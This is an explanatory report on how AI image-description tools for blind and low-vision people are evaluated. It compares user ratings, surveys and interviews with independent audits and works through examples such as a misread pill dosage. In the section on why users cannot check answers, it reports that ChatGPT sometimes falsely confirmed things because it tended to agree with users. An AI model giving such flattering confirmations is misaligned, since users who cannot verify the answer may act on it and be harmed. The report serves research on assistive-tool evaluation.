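# Testing AI assistive tools with blind and low-vision people: what users report and what technical checks find

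## What AI tools do blind people use, and why are they hard to test?

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use AI tools to read labels and letters, to learn what is in a photo or a room, and to find their way. Most of these tools run on a phone or a pair of smart glasses. Apps and devices that turn camera images into words are called visual interpretation tools. The newest ones use multimodal models, which take images as well as text and answer in text or speech, so a user can ask about a picture and follow up with more questions.

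Researchers judge these tools in two main ways. Some collect subjective reports from users through ratings, diaries, surveys or interviews. Others run audits, in which someone other than the user or the maker checks the tool's output against the image or other evidence. The two methods often give conflicting results, mostly because a person who cannot see the image often cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

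### Blindness is a range

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people range from those who perceive no light to those with a fair amount of usable sight. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Blindness and vision impairment* classes distance vision impairment as mild when acuity is worse than 6/12, moderate when worse than 6/18, severe when worse than 6/60 and blindness when worse than 3/60. Someone with 3/60 vision has to stand three metres away to make out what a person with typical sight can make out at sixty. The United States sets the threshold for "legal blindness" at 20/200 in feet, or 6/60 in metres, so many legally blind people can see a good deal.

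Roughly 85 percent of people with eye disorders have some remaining sight, according to VisionAware, an American information service on sight loss. The figure comes from a handbook by Maureen Duffy, which ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, cites for the estimate that about 15 percent are totally blind. Light perception falls between total blindness and low vision, and some people describe it as knowing whether the lamp in a room is on.

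These differences decide how much of a tool's output a person can check. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, watched eight people use ChatGPT's live video mode indoors and outdoors. One man's left eye had a visual field less than half a degree wide, and he needed the right lighting to identify a colour. One woman had usable sight in one eye with a magnifier. Three participants had been blind from birth and perceived only light. An 18-year-old with Stargardt disease, which damages central vision, held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, because he could not make out the details. (The answer, the bar marked 70 percent, was right.)

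Six of those eight people described themselves as blind, but most BLV people have low vision. A small study can therefore describe blind users well and still miss people with low vision, some of whom would notice a wrong colour or a missing object by looking.

### From volunteers to multimodal models

The first visual interpretation systems relied on sighted people. The research system VizWiz sent a blind person's photo and question to sighted volunteers online. Users could ask only one question per photo, and the answer often came late. Be My Eyes and Aira then replaced the photo with a live video call to a sighted person. Apps such as TapTapSee and Microsoft's Seeing AI removed the human helper. The user pointed the phone and heard a caption or the text on a page, but couldn't ask about anything the caption left out. Multimodal models made such questions possible, as Gonzalez Penuela, Jung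 and colleagues (2026) explain in their history of the field in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. Seeing AI and Be My AI, the AI assistant in the Be My Eyes app, both adopted these models, and in December 2024 OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT's voice mode.

By late 2026, blind people have many AI tools to choose from, including some from the big phone makers. Several apps, including Be My AI, Seeing AI and Envision, describe a photo and then answer follow-up questions. In May, Apple (2026) announced the same ability for VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, and for Magnifier, which serves people with low vision through a high-contrast display. The VoiceOver version also covers scanned bills and personal records. Apple's *Accessibility Features* now lists both. Envision (2026) has worked with Google and the chip designer Arm to run scene description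 on the phone itself.

Reading text is the simplest use of these tools and perhaps the most common. Microsoft's *Seeing AI App Launches on Android* lists reading mail and identifying everyday products as typical uses. Apple's Magnifier has a mode that reads aloud the text beside the user's fingertip as they point at the buttons on an appliance or a checkout keypad.

With live video conversation, users don't have to take a photo. On 1 October 2026, Google launched Guided Vision for Android phones, a mode of its Gemini Live voice assistant. According to *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026), the mode describes aloud what the camera picks up and, when the framing is poor, prompts the user to pan right, tilt down or step back. Suggested uses include reading tiny labels, finding a dropped earbud and matching clothes. Google developed it with Aira,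 and more than 1,000 of Aira's trusted testers took part.

Smart glasses leave the user's hands free. Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* advertises spoken descriptions, text reading and voice-activated calls to Be My Eyes volunteers. Other developers also make apps for the glasses. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes a safari in Kenya that Karen Morad, a blind 16-year-old from Cairo, took wearing Meta glasses with ScribeMe, an app her brother developed. She heard a running commentary on the animals, including how far away they were and what they were doing.

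Some tools help blind people navigate. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026) lists OKO, which helps with pedestrian signals, and GoodMaps, Waymap and NaviLens, which guide people through buildings that support these apps. Companies sometimes abandon navigation aids. Microsoft dropped Soundscape, an audio navigation app, though a community version still exists, and Toyota spent nearly $300 million on a wearable aid called BLAID and cancelled it before release.

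Blind people still get help from humans too. Be My Eyes (2026) reports 10 million volunteers and more than 1 million BLV users. Aira employs professional interpreters, and Chang and colleagues cite a price of $65 a month. Volunteers are not always available, professionals cost money, and some people do not want a stranger looking at their mail. Aira now also offers an AI interpreter that it built with Google. In Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch*, Aira's Alicia Omoigui explained that a human interpreter can take over the call at any time.

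### Why the user often cannot check the answer

A sighted person can check a bad caption against the picture, but a blind person has only the caption. Some mistakes become obvious, as when a tin that the app identified as soup turns out to hold peaches. Users notice others late or never. Karen Morad could enjoy the safari commentary even though she couldn't tell whether an animal was 20 metres away or 50, and the distance mattered little.

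Asking the tool again is a weak check because both answers come from the same source. One of Chang and colleagues' participants, blind from birth, wanted ChatGPT to read a label. ChatGPT asked him to angle the object to reduce glare. He was not sure how to do that, so he tried something and asked whether it was better. ChatGPT said it was and read the label, but he had to trust it about both the picture quality and the label's content. Chang and colleagues also recorded wrong confirmations, which they attributed to a tendency to agree with the user. Sometimes ChatGPT asked its blind users to check something by eye.

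Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that users may take an answer's length, detail and human-like style as signs that it is reliable, but a wrong answer can have all of these.

Blind users are best placed to judge whether an AI tool is useful, but they often can't easily tell whether its answer is right. Sighted auditors can spot a wrong digit by comparing the output with the ground truth, the answer they treat as correct, which usually comes from sighted people looking at the image. But auditors are less likely to know what the user wanted, so if they score only accuracy, they could pass an accurate description that buries the one fact the user needed. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reported that University of Maryland researchers found this fault in Be My AI, which gave long answers instead of the specific detail the user wanted.

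### From a wrong answer to harm

Four things have to happen before a wrong answer hurts anyone. The output is wrong, the user does not notice, the user acts on it, and the act has a cost. If any one of them fails to happen, that answer does no harm. For a single use of a tool, the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(wrong) × P(unnoticed, if wrong) × P(acted on, if wrong and unnoticed) × P(cost, if acted on)

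Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built an app, VisionPal, on OpenAI's GPT-4o model to imitate apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI. Twenty blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks for tasks that included identifying medications and confirming dosages. The errors that the researchers call hard to notice included wrong dosages, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. For example, a woman who has to take 200 mg a day might photograph a new bottle of 200 mg tablets, ask for the strength, and be told 100 mg.

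*The output is wrong.* The answer is a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the image supports. Even one misread digit counts. Her question was answerable, meaning the photo held enough evidence for a definite answer. If she had photographed the back of the bottle, the best response would have been to abstain, or decline to answer. Models also abstain because of content rules, sometimes inconsistently. VisionPal declined to read names and addresses on letters for some participants but read out salary details and medical labels with full names for others. Abstaining on a legible label doesn't mislead her, but it leaves her without the answer.

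A blind person may not notice when an app misreads the strength on a pill bottle, because the voice is clear and the bottle feels like any other. She might grow suspicious if she remembers the strength of her last prescription, but that depends partly on her trust, which here means how far she says she believes the tool. Calibration, or how closely her trust follows the tool's actual accuracy from case to case, would protect her. If an app describes rooms well but reads small print on curved surfaces poorly, a well-calibrated user believes its description of a room and doubts its reading of a pill bottle. Someone who rates her trust in every answer at four out of five is badly calibrated, even if the app is right 80 percent of the time.

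*She acts on it.* Reliance is acting on the tool's answer without another check. Believing that each tablet holds 100 mg, she takes two. If she had called a volunteer or a pharmacist first, the chain would have stopped there. Trust and reliance often go together, but a person may doubt the app and rely on it anyway because it is eleven at night, or trust it and still check because the question is about medicine. Apple advises against relying on VoiceOver or Magnifier where someone could come to harm, for navigation, or for diagnosing or treating a medical condition. Keverenge gives a similar warning about Guided Vision and obstacles. These warnings address only the third link in the chain, and the convenience of an app that reads small print makes them harder to follow.

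If an AI tool misreads a 200 mg tablet as 100 mg, a blind woman who needs 200 mg may take two tablets and get 400 mg. With some drugs, the double dose would have no effect or make her unwell for a few hours, but with others it would be an emergency. If the tool instead misread a 100 mg tablet as 200 mg, she would take half her dose and might not notice for weeks.

The usual methods each get hold of a different part of this chain.

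| Link | In the example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Answer of 100 mg for a 200 mg tablet | Audit |
| The user does not notice | Nothing about the bottle gives the error away | Users' judgements set beside an audit of the same answers |
| The user acts on it | She takes two tablets | Task tests and, less directly, diaries and interviews |
| The act has a cost | A double dose | Task tests that count outcomes |

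Ratings don't have their own row. A trust rating is indirect evidence about the second and third links, since people who trust a tool are less likely to look for errors and more likely to act on its output. But a high rating is equally consistent with a tool that is nearly always right and one whose mistakes nobody notices. Response bias, a distortion caused by the study itself, may also affect the rating, as when a participant wants to please the researcher who built the app.

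An audit and a diary study can produce very different error counts. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a group of users reads 1,000 labels with an AI tool and gets 50 wrong answers. The users notice 15 of the errors. They act on 30 of the other 35, and 3 of those actions cause real harm. An audit would find all 50 errors. A diary study would find about 15, most of them harmless because the users caught them. It would miss the three harmful errors unless someone later traced an illness back to a label.

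Task tests come closest to measuring outcomes, for jobs where researchers can watch the result. Engineers at Harvard compared Mobilio, their navigation app, with Google Maps, giving users a cane in both cases. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* reports that in early tests, users travelled faster and had significantly fewer collisions with obstacles when using Mobilio. An observer can count collisions whether or not the user blames the app. Even in task tests, though, researchers cannot always see the full outcome. Two researchers walked with each of Chang and colleagues' participants and stepped in when safety required it, so they could record dangerous guidance but not what it would have led to. Outcomes are even harder to study with medicines, because researchers cannot ethically let a participant swallow the wrong dose.

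The chain does not specify what counts as an error or a harm. A mismatched jacket at a job interview may seem trivial to a sighted auditor but matter a great deal to the person wearing it. In participatory evaluation, blind and low-vision people help decide what to test and what counts as failure, as well as serving as test users.

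## What do ratings and interviews show, and how biased are they?

In many studies of visual interpretation tools, users rate an answer or a whole app from one to five, usually for satisfaction and for trust. These ratings are quick to collect, and researchers can use them to compare tools or follow one tool over several weeks. But researchers can't tell from a rating alone why the user chose it. A blind man who gives an app two out of five may have got a wrong answer, or he may have got the right one after six attempts to fit a label into the frame.

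### What each method measures

The System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard questionnaire, has ten statements, half favourable to the product and half unfavourable. Users rate each from one (strongly disagree) to five (strongly agree). The researcher subtracts one from each answer to a favourable statement and subtracts each answer to an unfavourable statement from five, then adds the ten results and multiplies by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. Someone who strongly agrees with everything gets (5 × 4 + 5 × 0) × 2.5 = 50, so a habit of agreeing with every statement doesn't produce a high score.

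NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload by having users rate mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. Pointing a camera at something you can't see takes work, and only the user can report how much. The rating of success is less reliable, because someone who heard a wrong dosage and did not notice would report that the task went well.

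In a diary study, participants record what they used the tool for and how it went, soon after each use. The VisionPal participants, for example, rated that app during ordinary use. Diaries capture tasks that researchers might not think to test in a lab, and they depend less on memory than a survey about the past year. But keeping a diary takes effort, so participants may not record uses they find dull.

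Researchers use interviews to find out why people respond to a tool as they do. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of questions but also follows up on what the participant raises. Researchers then read the transcripts and attach short labels, called codes, to passages. A complaint about glare might get the code "camera guidance". They group related codes into themes, and often two people code the same transcript and compare results. Interviews can bring out workarounds, such as asking a neighbour to confirm a reading, and matters of dignity, such as not wanting a relative to read your bank letters. Sharma, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 blind and low-vision people about how they use generative AI to manage visual privacy, which testing the tools on a set of photos could not have shown.

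Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a problem is. If 5 of 14 people mention a problem, the other nine may have it too but not have brought it up. The samples are also small. In *What Do We Mean by “Accessibility Research”?*, Mack, McDonnell and colleagues reviewed accessibility papers from 1994 to 2019 and found a median of 13 disabled or older participants per study.

### The American Foundation for the Blind survey

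Surveys reach far more people. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) surveyed 1,735 American adults who use AI, 1,070 with disabilities and 665 without. Respondents could answer online, by video call or in American Sign Language between July and mid-October 2025. Nineteen disability organisations helped shape the questions.

The main report came out in March 2026. In August, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the 622 respondents who had used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of these, 290 were BLV, 168 were sighted people with other disabilities and 164 had no disability. Two of the results seem to pull in opposite directions:

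- 61 of the 290 BLV users (21 percent) said that an AI mistake had hurt them, against 29 of the 332 sighted users (9 percent).
- Disabled users rated the descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did. About 68 percent of disabled users called them mostly or extremely accurate, against 59 percent of nondisabled users.

The rating gap is less certain than the harm gap. At nine points, it is only just larger than chance would produce with 164 nondisabled users, and the disabled group mixes blind and low-vision people with sighted people who have other disabilities. The harm gap is too wide for chance to explain.

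Both results can be true. Suppose someone uses an app 200 times a year and it is right 98 percent of the time. She would be correct to call it mostly accurate, but she would still get four wrong answers a year, any of which might hurt her.

Like a diary, the survey could count only the errors that people noticed. Hanuschock and Silverman quote two BLV or other disabled users who caught the mistake in time. One had used AI to read and fill in tax forms, and would have filed serious errors "if I had not checked the information with a human". The other asked for the directions on a tube of topical medication and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", which was obviously wrong for a cream. If the app had said to apply it four times a day when the label said twice, the mistake might never have reached the survey. Some of the 61 reports may also be near misses like these, so the figure could overstate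 or understate the number of injuries.

Hanuschock and Silverman offer two explanations for the gap in harm between BLV and sighted users. BLV users often can't confirm an answer by looking, and some use the tools for higher-stakes tasks, such as reading financial or medical information. Reading text was the most common use in both groups, reported by 93 percent of BLV users and 60 percent of sighted users. About 76 percent of BLV users also asked for details of objects, such as what was in a can.

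Frequency of use may matter even more. Among BLV users, 51 percent used AI descriptions at least once a day, against 9 percent of sighted users. If a daily user counts as 365 uses a year, a weekly user as 52 and everyone else as 12, the average BLV user has about 200 uses a year and the average sighted user about 55. (The published shares for sighted users add up to 110 percent, so the second figure is approximate.) By this rough estimate, BLV users used AI descriptions nearly four times as often but were only about two and a half times as likely to report harm, so they may have reported slightly less harm per use than sighted users did.

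That would be surprising if blind users face higher stakes and can't check the picture. They may not notice many of the errors, they may be more practised or more careful, or people who have been hurt by a tool may use it less. The survey can't separate these explanations because nobody checked the answers that respondents had received.

The higher accuracy ratings also have several possible causes. Blind users may miss errors that sighted users see. They may compare the tool with having no description, while sighted users compare it with the picture. They may use it more for reading printed text, which could be easier for the AI than describing a scene. Disabled respondents may also be more generous in their ratings.

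The same survey has some evidence that disabled people do not rate every AI tool generously. They rated AI captions, which turn speech into text, as less accurate than nondisabled people did. Among disabled users, 50 percent called the captions mostly accurate, compared with 59 percent of nondisabled users. Most of the disabled caption users (473 of 527) could hear, so they could compare the captions with the speech. Disabled respondents were generous only about the tool whose mistakes many of them could not perceive. The groups who rated the two tools overlap but are not the same, so this is only a hint.

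Surveys are more reliable on questions that only the respondent can answer. Hanuschock and Silverman asked people whether they would rather have an AI tool or a human read their sensitive documents. If the tool did not save or share the images, 60 percent preferred the AI. If it shared them with a tech company, 17 percent of disabled users and 28 percent of nondisabled users did. Disabled people were less willing than others to trade privacy for access, contrary to a common assumption.

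Open-ended questions revealed needs that a rating would not show. The researchers sorted users' suggestions for better descriptions into four themes: accessibility, new features, accuracy and privacy. Blind and low-vision users asked most about accessibility, especially help aiming the camera. One totally blind person complained that the app kept reporting too little light and wanted it to turn on the flashlight automatically. Another wanted it to read barcodes on packages from discount stores.

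All the respondents used AI, so the survey leaves out anyone who stopped using it after a bad experience with these tools.

### Why blind participants may rate a poor system highly

Trewin, Marques and Guerreiro (2015), in *Usage of Subjective Scales in Accessibility Research*, investigated whether disabled participants rate technology too kindly. They first reviewed papers published between 2010 and 2014 at ASSETS, the main conference on accessible computing, and found 51 studies that used rating scales. Participants could answer anonymously in only 8 percent of them. Most researchers read the questions aloud, which helps people who can't see a form but means they give their ratings directly to the researcher. In 94 percent of the studies, the researchers wrote their own items instead of using a standard questionnaire such as SUS. Three-quarters of the items were worded positively, so a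 participant who agreed with everything would give the product a high rating.

The average rating in the accessibility papers was 3.64 out of 5, only slightly above the 3.55 in typical usability studies. Within the accessibility papers the difference was larger, with participants giving the researchers' own inventions 3.74 and existing technology 2.9. Some of this gap may be deserved, since researchers build new tools to improve on old ones, but the averages alone can't show how much.

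Trewin and colleagues set up two telephone information systems, one well designed and one with deliberate usability problems, so they knew in advance which was harder to use. Sixteen people with visual impairments and sixteen graduate students each looked up four pieces of information on each system. After each task, they rated how easy it had been from one to seven.

Everyone completed every task. The students rated the spoiled system 0.86 points lower than the good one. The visually impaired participants rated it only 0.13 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance, although they took longer on it and made more navigation errors. One took a roundabout route and spent over 200 seconds on a task, but rated its ease at six out of seven. Ratings also matched completion times less closely in the visually impaired group, where the correlation was 0.50, than among the students, where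 it was 0.70. The two measures therefore shared about a quarter of their variation in the visually impaired group and about half among the students.

Trewin and colleagues could not show that visually impaired people give higher ratings across the board, because many ratings in both groups were already near the top of the scale (a ceiling effect). The groups also differed in more than sight, since graduate students are likely to be younger than the average visually impaired volunteer and may be more used to criticising software. Sixteen people per group is also a small sample for any claim about blind people in general.

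The experiment still matters for studies of AI descriptions because both systems worked entirely by sound. The visually impaired participants heard everything the students heard, so they could perceive the bad design, but their ratings were insensitive to it. A blind user judging an AI description of a picture has the same tendency to rate kindly, if that explains the ratings, and also can't see the picture to spot errors.

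Several things could explain why someone would give six out of seven to a task that took more than three minutes. Trewin and colleagues suggest that people who meet inaccessible systems every day may find a clumsy but usable one very easy by comparison. Participants may also want to encourage researchers who are working on accessibility. Or the rating may have been accurate, because people who use audio interfaces all the time may have found the tasks easier than the students did.

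### Pleasing the researcher

The best measurement of participants' wish to please comes from a study unrelated to blindness. In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (human-computer interaction), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India: 200 students at an elite science institute and 250 auto-rickshaw drivers. An interviewer showed each man a 21-second music video on two identical phones, told him that one phone "uses my new player" and asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

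In the first experiment, the two videos were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, so those with a preference favored the interviewer's phone by about 2.5 to 1. The ratio was lowest, 1.7 to 1, when a local Indian woman interviewed students, and highest, 5 to 1, when a white foreigner interviewed rickshaw drivers through a translator.

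In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting the resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving the frame rate. The interviewer then said the worse video was hers. Each row below shows the answers of 50 rickshaw drivers.

| Who claimed the bad video | Preferred the bad video | Preferred the good video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
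| Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Foreign interviewer with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |

The 27 to 19 result is not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that the drivers preferred the bad video. But a researcher who had only those answers could not have discovered that her own product was worse. Students were less swayed, but 10 of 50 chose the bad video when the foreign interviewer claimed it, compared with 1 of 50 when nobody did.

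Many of the men explained their choices in detail. After watching two identical clips, one student praised the interviewer's player for its better frame rate and clearer resolution. Dell and colleagues concluded that the participants mostly believed what they said. Honest participants can therefore give biased answers, and a vivid interview quotation doesn't prove that the participant perceived what they describe.

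Psychologists call the cues that let participants guess what a researcher hopes to find *demand characteristics*. Dell and colleagues argue that no study can eliminate them, since participants will guess at the hypothesis anyway. They measured the effect among men in one city, with a wide gap in social status between interviewer and participant, and the translator's presence may have added to it. Dividing a blind participant's rating by their figure of 2.5 would therefore not be a valid correction. But some of the men in Bangalore chose the blurred screen even though they could see both, and a blind person judging a description has less evidence to weigh against the researcher's hopes.

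Calling a product new has a similar effect, even when no one claims to have built it. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically but differed in colour or font, and one was labelled "old" and the other "new". Up to 77 percent of participants preferred the product labelled "new", and ratings of the search engine rose by as much as 7.1 percent. Performance changed less, and mainly in errors. An AI describer built on the latest model usually comes with this kind of label, so some of the improvement users report after an update may be due to the announcement.

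### What accessibility researchers see

In *Accept or Address?*, Ming, Heung and colleagues (2021) interviewed 27 accessibility researchers about response bias in their own studies. The interviewees included doctoral students, professors and people in industry, and had worked with blind, deaf, neurodivergent and other disabled participants.

Several described participants who saw the study as a kindness and responded gratefully. Others had met what Ming and colleagues call "performing ability", in which participants who have spent a lifetime having to prove themselves talk about what they can do and leave out what they find hard. This could distort a study of an AI tool in ways the ratings wouldn't show. A blind man who says he manages perfectly well with the app may be describing his own competence, including all the rechecking he does.

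Bias can also make the evaluation of a good tool too negative. Some participants expected little from new gadgets because they had heard many promises about earlier ones that turned out to be useless. Disabled critics call a well-meant invention that solves no real problem a "disability dongle". In the other direction, researchers reported that participants had praised some technologies in a study but would never have used them at home.

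These are the researchers' own accounts, and they come from the same method the researchers question. Ming and colleagues did not measure how often or by how much gratitude inflates ratings. They add a list of causes to the experimental evidence, and those causes call for different remedies.

The researcher's relationship with the participant is one source of bias. The community of blind people who join technology studies is small, and teams often go back to people they know. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind computer users look for technical help, recruited its 14 interviewees through a contact list from earlier studies and by asking participants to tell others. People who know the researchers may speak more freely, or they may be reluctant to disappoint them. They may also have joined the list because they are unusually interested in technology.

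### Reducing the bias

Anonymity removes some of the pressure to be polite, and people tend to agree with statements less readily on the web than when an interviewer asks. The survey *Navigating Independence* (2026), which asked visually impaired people how they manage in unfamiliar places, put 17 closed and two open questions in an accessible online form and collected no identifying information. A visually impaired user helped to test the form. However, nobody can ask anonymous respondents what they meant, and the researchers dropped incomplete submissions, so the results leave out anyone who gave up partway. In tests of AI tools, a fully anonymous rating also can't be matched to the photo and answer it concerns, so researchers who want to compare ratings with an audit need at least a code number for each participant.

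Using an interviewer with no stake in the product also helps. In Bangalore, the number of rickshaw drivers who chose the bad video fell from 27 to 18 when a local woman replaced the foreigner and her translator, and to 4 when the interviewer dropped the claim that one player was hers. The claim of ownership had a larger effect than the change of interviewer. Dell and colleagues note that researchers can rarely hide every connection to a new system. Still, a team that has built an app for blind people can hire someone else to run the interviews, give the app a neutral name, and test it beside a rival.

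Researchers can test whether ratings reflect quality by having participants also rate a deliberately worse system. For example, a team could compare a label reader with a copy that makes users take each photo twice, presenting the two in random order without saying which is the real one. If both get the same ratings, the ratings aren't sensitive to a flaw of that size, and a high score for the real app means little. The flaw has to be one that blind users can perceive. If the copy instead misread one label in five, it might get the same ratings because a wrong answer sounds just like a right one, and the team couldn't tell whether participants were being polite or hadn't noticed the errors.

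How questions are asked also affects the answers. Trewin and colleagues recommend standard scales with a balance of positive and negative items, and electronic forms instead of spoken questions where possible. Dell and colleagues advise asking for facts before opinions. "What did you last use the app for, and what did you do with the answer?" is harder to answer with a compliment than "How accurate is the app?", and may reveal whether the person acted on the answer or checked it first.

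### Should researchers remove bias or interpret it?

Some of the 27 researchers whom Ming and colleagues interviewed saw bias as part of any research with people and wanted to do less to counter it. One said that everything is biased "because it goes through a human". Several objected to the word "bias" itself. If a blind woman says that an app changed her life and a sighted researcher calls her answer response bias, he dismisses what she knows about her own life. Others worried more about the opposite mistake, spending years on a tool that people had praised out of politeness.

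Whether a high rating is good evidence depends on what it is used to show. If the question is whether an app makes someone's life easier, the rating should reflect how poor their other options are. Someone who would otherwise wait two days for a relative to read the mail may reasonably give a clumsy app five out of five. But that rating is poor evidence that the app is accurate, or that it is better than a rival the user has not tried, whatever the user's motives for giving it.

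Researchers also need other evidence to interpret a participant's answers. Ming and colleagues recommend looking for contradictions within a participant's account, combining several methods and noting who was in the room. Trewin and colleagues could ask why someone rated a slow, roundabout task six out of seven only because the researchers had timed it. To interpret ratings of AI image descriptions, researchers also need to know what was in the picture.

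## How is an AI tool's output checked independently?

An audit records what was in a photo and whether the tool described it correctly, which a user's rating does not. Auditors collect photos taken by blind and low-vision people, decide which questions can be answered from each photo, write down the correct answers, and sort the tool's replies into categories. Two or more people sort the same replies to check how much the results depend on who sorts them.

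### Collecting the photos

Most standard tests of AI models use photos taken by sighted people. Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen and his colleagues reviewed the existing tests before designing their own. They found that the photos had clear subjects and the questions were short, with obvious answers. A model can do well on such tests and still fail on a tilted photo that shows only half a label.

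Many audits still use VizWiz, a public dataset of photos and questions that blind people sent through a system of the same name.

Video is harder to find. For the test set *VIABench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered 530 videos that visually impaired people had posted on sites such as YouTube and Bilibili. They found few in which someone guides the user's hands or camera step by step, so trained annotators acted out another 231. The annotators had first labelled the real videos to learn how blind people move a camera, but they could see what they were filming. The real videos are also biased, because people who publish videos have more practice with a camera than most.

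### Deciding whether the photo holds the answer

A question can be unanswerable because the photo lacks the evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) points out that a question can also be unanswerable because the evidence supports several answers equally well. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that 27 percent of the 20,523 training questions in VizWiz and 32 percent of the 4,319 validation questions are unanswerable. A tool that always answers would get all of those wrong.

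Auditors can test whether a model declines to answer when it should, either with or without telling it that it may decline, and the results differ. *HalluPrism* (2026) tells each model to reply "unanswerable" if the photo is too unclear. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) objects that tests with such instructions measure whether a model can spot a bad question when prompted to look for one. A blind woman asking for the strength on a pill bottle doesn't tell the model that it may decline, although the app's maker may have already given it that instruction.

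Madhusudhan and colleagues tested how the wording of instructions affects whether a model declines questions it can't answer. They took science and engineering questions that came with images, and made about half of them unanswerable by cropping or blurring the images or rewriting the questions. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5 declined 5 percent of the unanswerable questions. When the instructions stated consequences for wrong answers, it declined 37 percent, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 68 to 62 percent.

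Adding a second copy of a model to check the first one's answers had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone declined 1 percent of the unanswerable questions and answered 61 percent of the answerable ones correctly. With the checker, it declined 83 percent of the unanswerable questions but answered only 38 percent of the answerable ones correctly, so an auditor who reported only one of these figures would give a misleading picture of the paired system. The models were also more likely to decline when the evidence was missing than when it was degraded. This suggests they may answer questions about blurry photos of labels when they should decline, though none of the test images came from blind or low-vision people.

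### Writing the categories

The auditors then establish the correct answer, preferably before they see the tool's answer, because a fluent answer can sway someone trying to read a blurry label. These auditors are usually sighted, which raises separate objections.

They also write the scoring categories in advance. In the pill bottle example, the user asks for the strength of her tablets, which is 200 mg:

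| Category | The photo shows the strength | The photo shows only the back of the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "200 mg" | No such answer exists |
| Partly correct | The drug's name, without the strength | A true description that doesn't mention that the strength is missing |
| False | "100 mg" | Any strength, even a lucky guess |
| Abstained | "I can't read the strength" (a missed answer) | "I can't read the strength" (the right response) |

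The categories used to score answers can change a tool's accuracy figure a good deal. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and 20 are partly correct, the tool is 60 percent accurate when only fully correct answers count and 80 percent accurate when partly correct ones count too. Researchers write their own categories to suit the task, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did for VisionPal's answers, so readers can't safely compare accuracy figures from two audits without checking how each audit scored answers.

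### Measuring agreement between coders

Even with written rules, coders disagree. One may accept "soft drink" for a can of cola, and another may insist on the brand. Suppose that two coders each judge the same 100 answers:

| | Coder B: correct | Coder B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: correct | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Coder A: wrong | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers. But both coders call most answers correct, so they would agree often even if they judged at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

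κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Multiplying the two coders' rates for each category and adding the results gives the chance agreement. Coder A says "correct" 79 percent of the time and coder B 76 percent, so by chance both would say "correct" on 0.79 × 0.76 = 0.600 of the answers and "wrong" on 0.21 × 0.24 = 0.050, for a total of about 0.65. The observed agreement is 0.85, so κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, which means the coders' agreement was a little over half of the way from chance to perfect.

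A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A common rule of thumb calls 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but these bands are only a convention. When errors are rare, kappa can be very low even though the coders seldom disagree. For example, two coders might check 100 answers and both mark 84 correct and one wrong. If the first coder alone marked 8 of the others wrong and the second coder alone marked the remaining 7 wrong, they would agree on 85 percent of the answers, but kappa would be about 0.04. They would agree on only one of the 16 answers that either of them marked wrong, and a safety audit most needs agreement on wrong answers.

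In the worked example, the tool's accuracy is between 70 and 85 percent, depending on how the coders settle the 15 disputed answers. Kappa also doesn't reflect mistakes that both coders make, such as reading a smudged 8 as a 3.

### Product photos: how Garg and colleagues did it

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, audited AI captions of food, medicine and household goods. They first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who regularly used AI to describe images. Respondents rated how often they encountered several kinds of error, from one (never) to six (very frequently). On average, they rated accurate captions that missed something critical as the most frequent (3.82) and completely made-up captions as the least frequent (2.66). One respondent's app would say only "beans", without the type. Another's identified a can of pears as peaches, to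 which that person's husband is very allergic.

The researchers based their scoring on these complaints. For each photo they recorded the product, brand and variety, such as flavour or "low sodium", and a caption had to get all of them right. A caption failed if it named Campbell's soup but not the kind of soup, or if it added a serious falsehood, such as calling one 12-ounce can a 12-pack.

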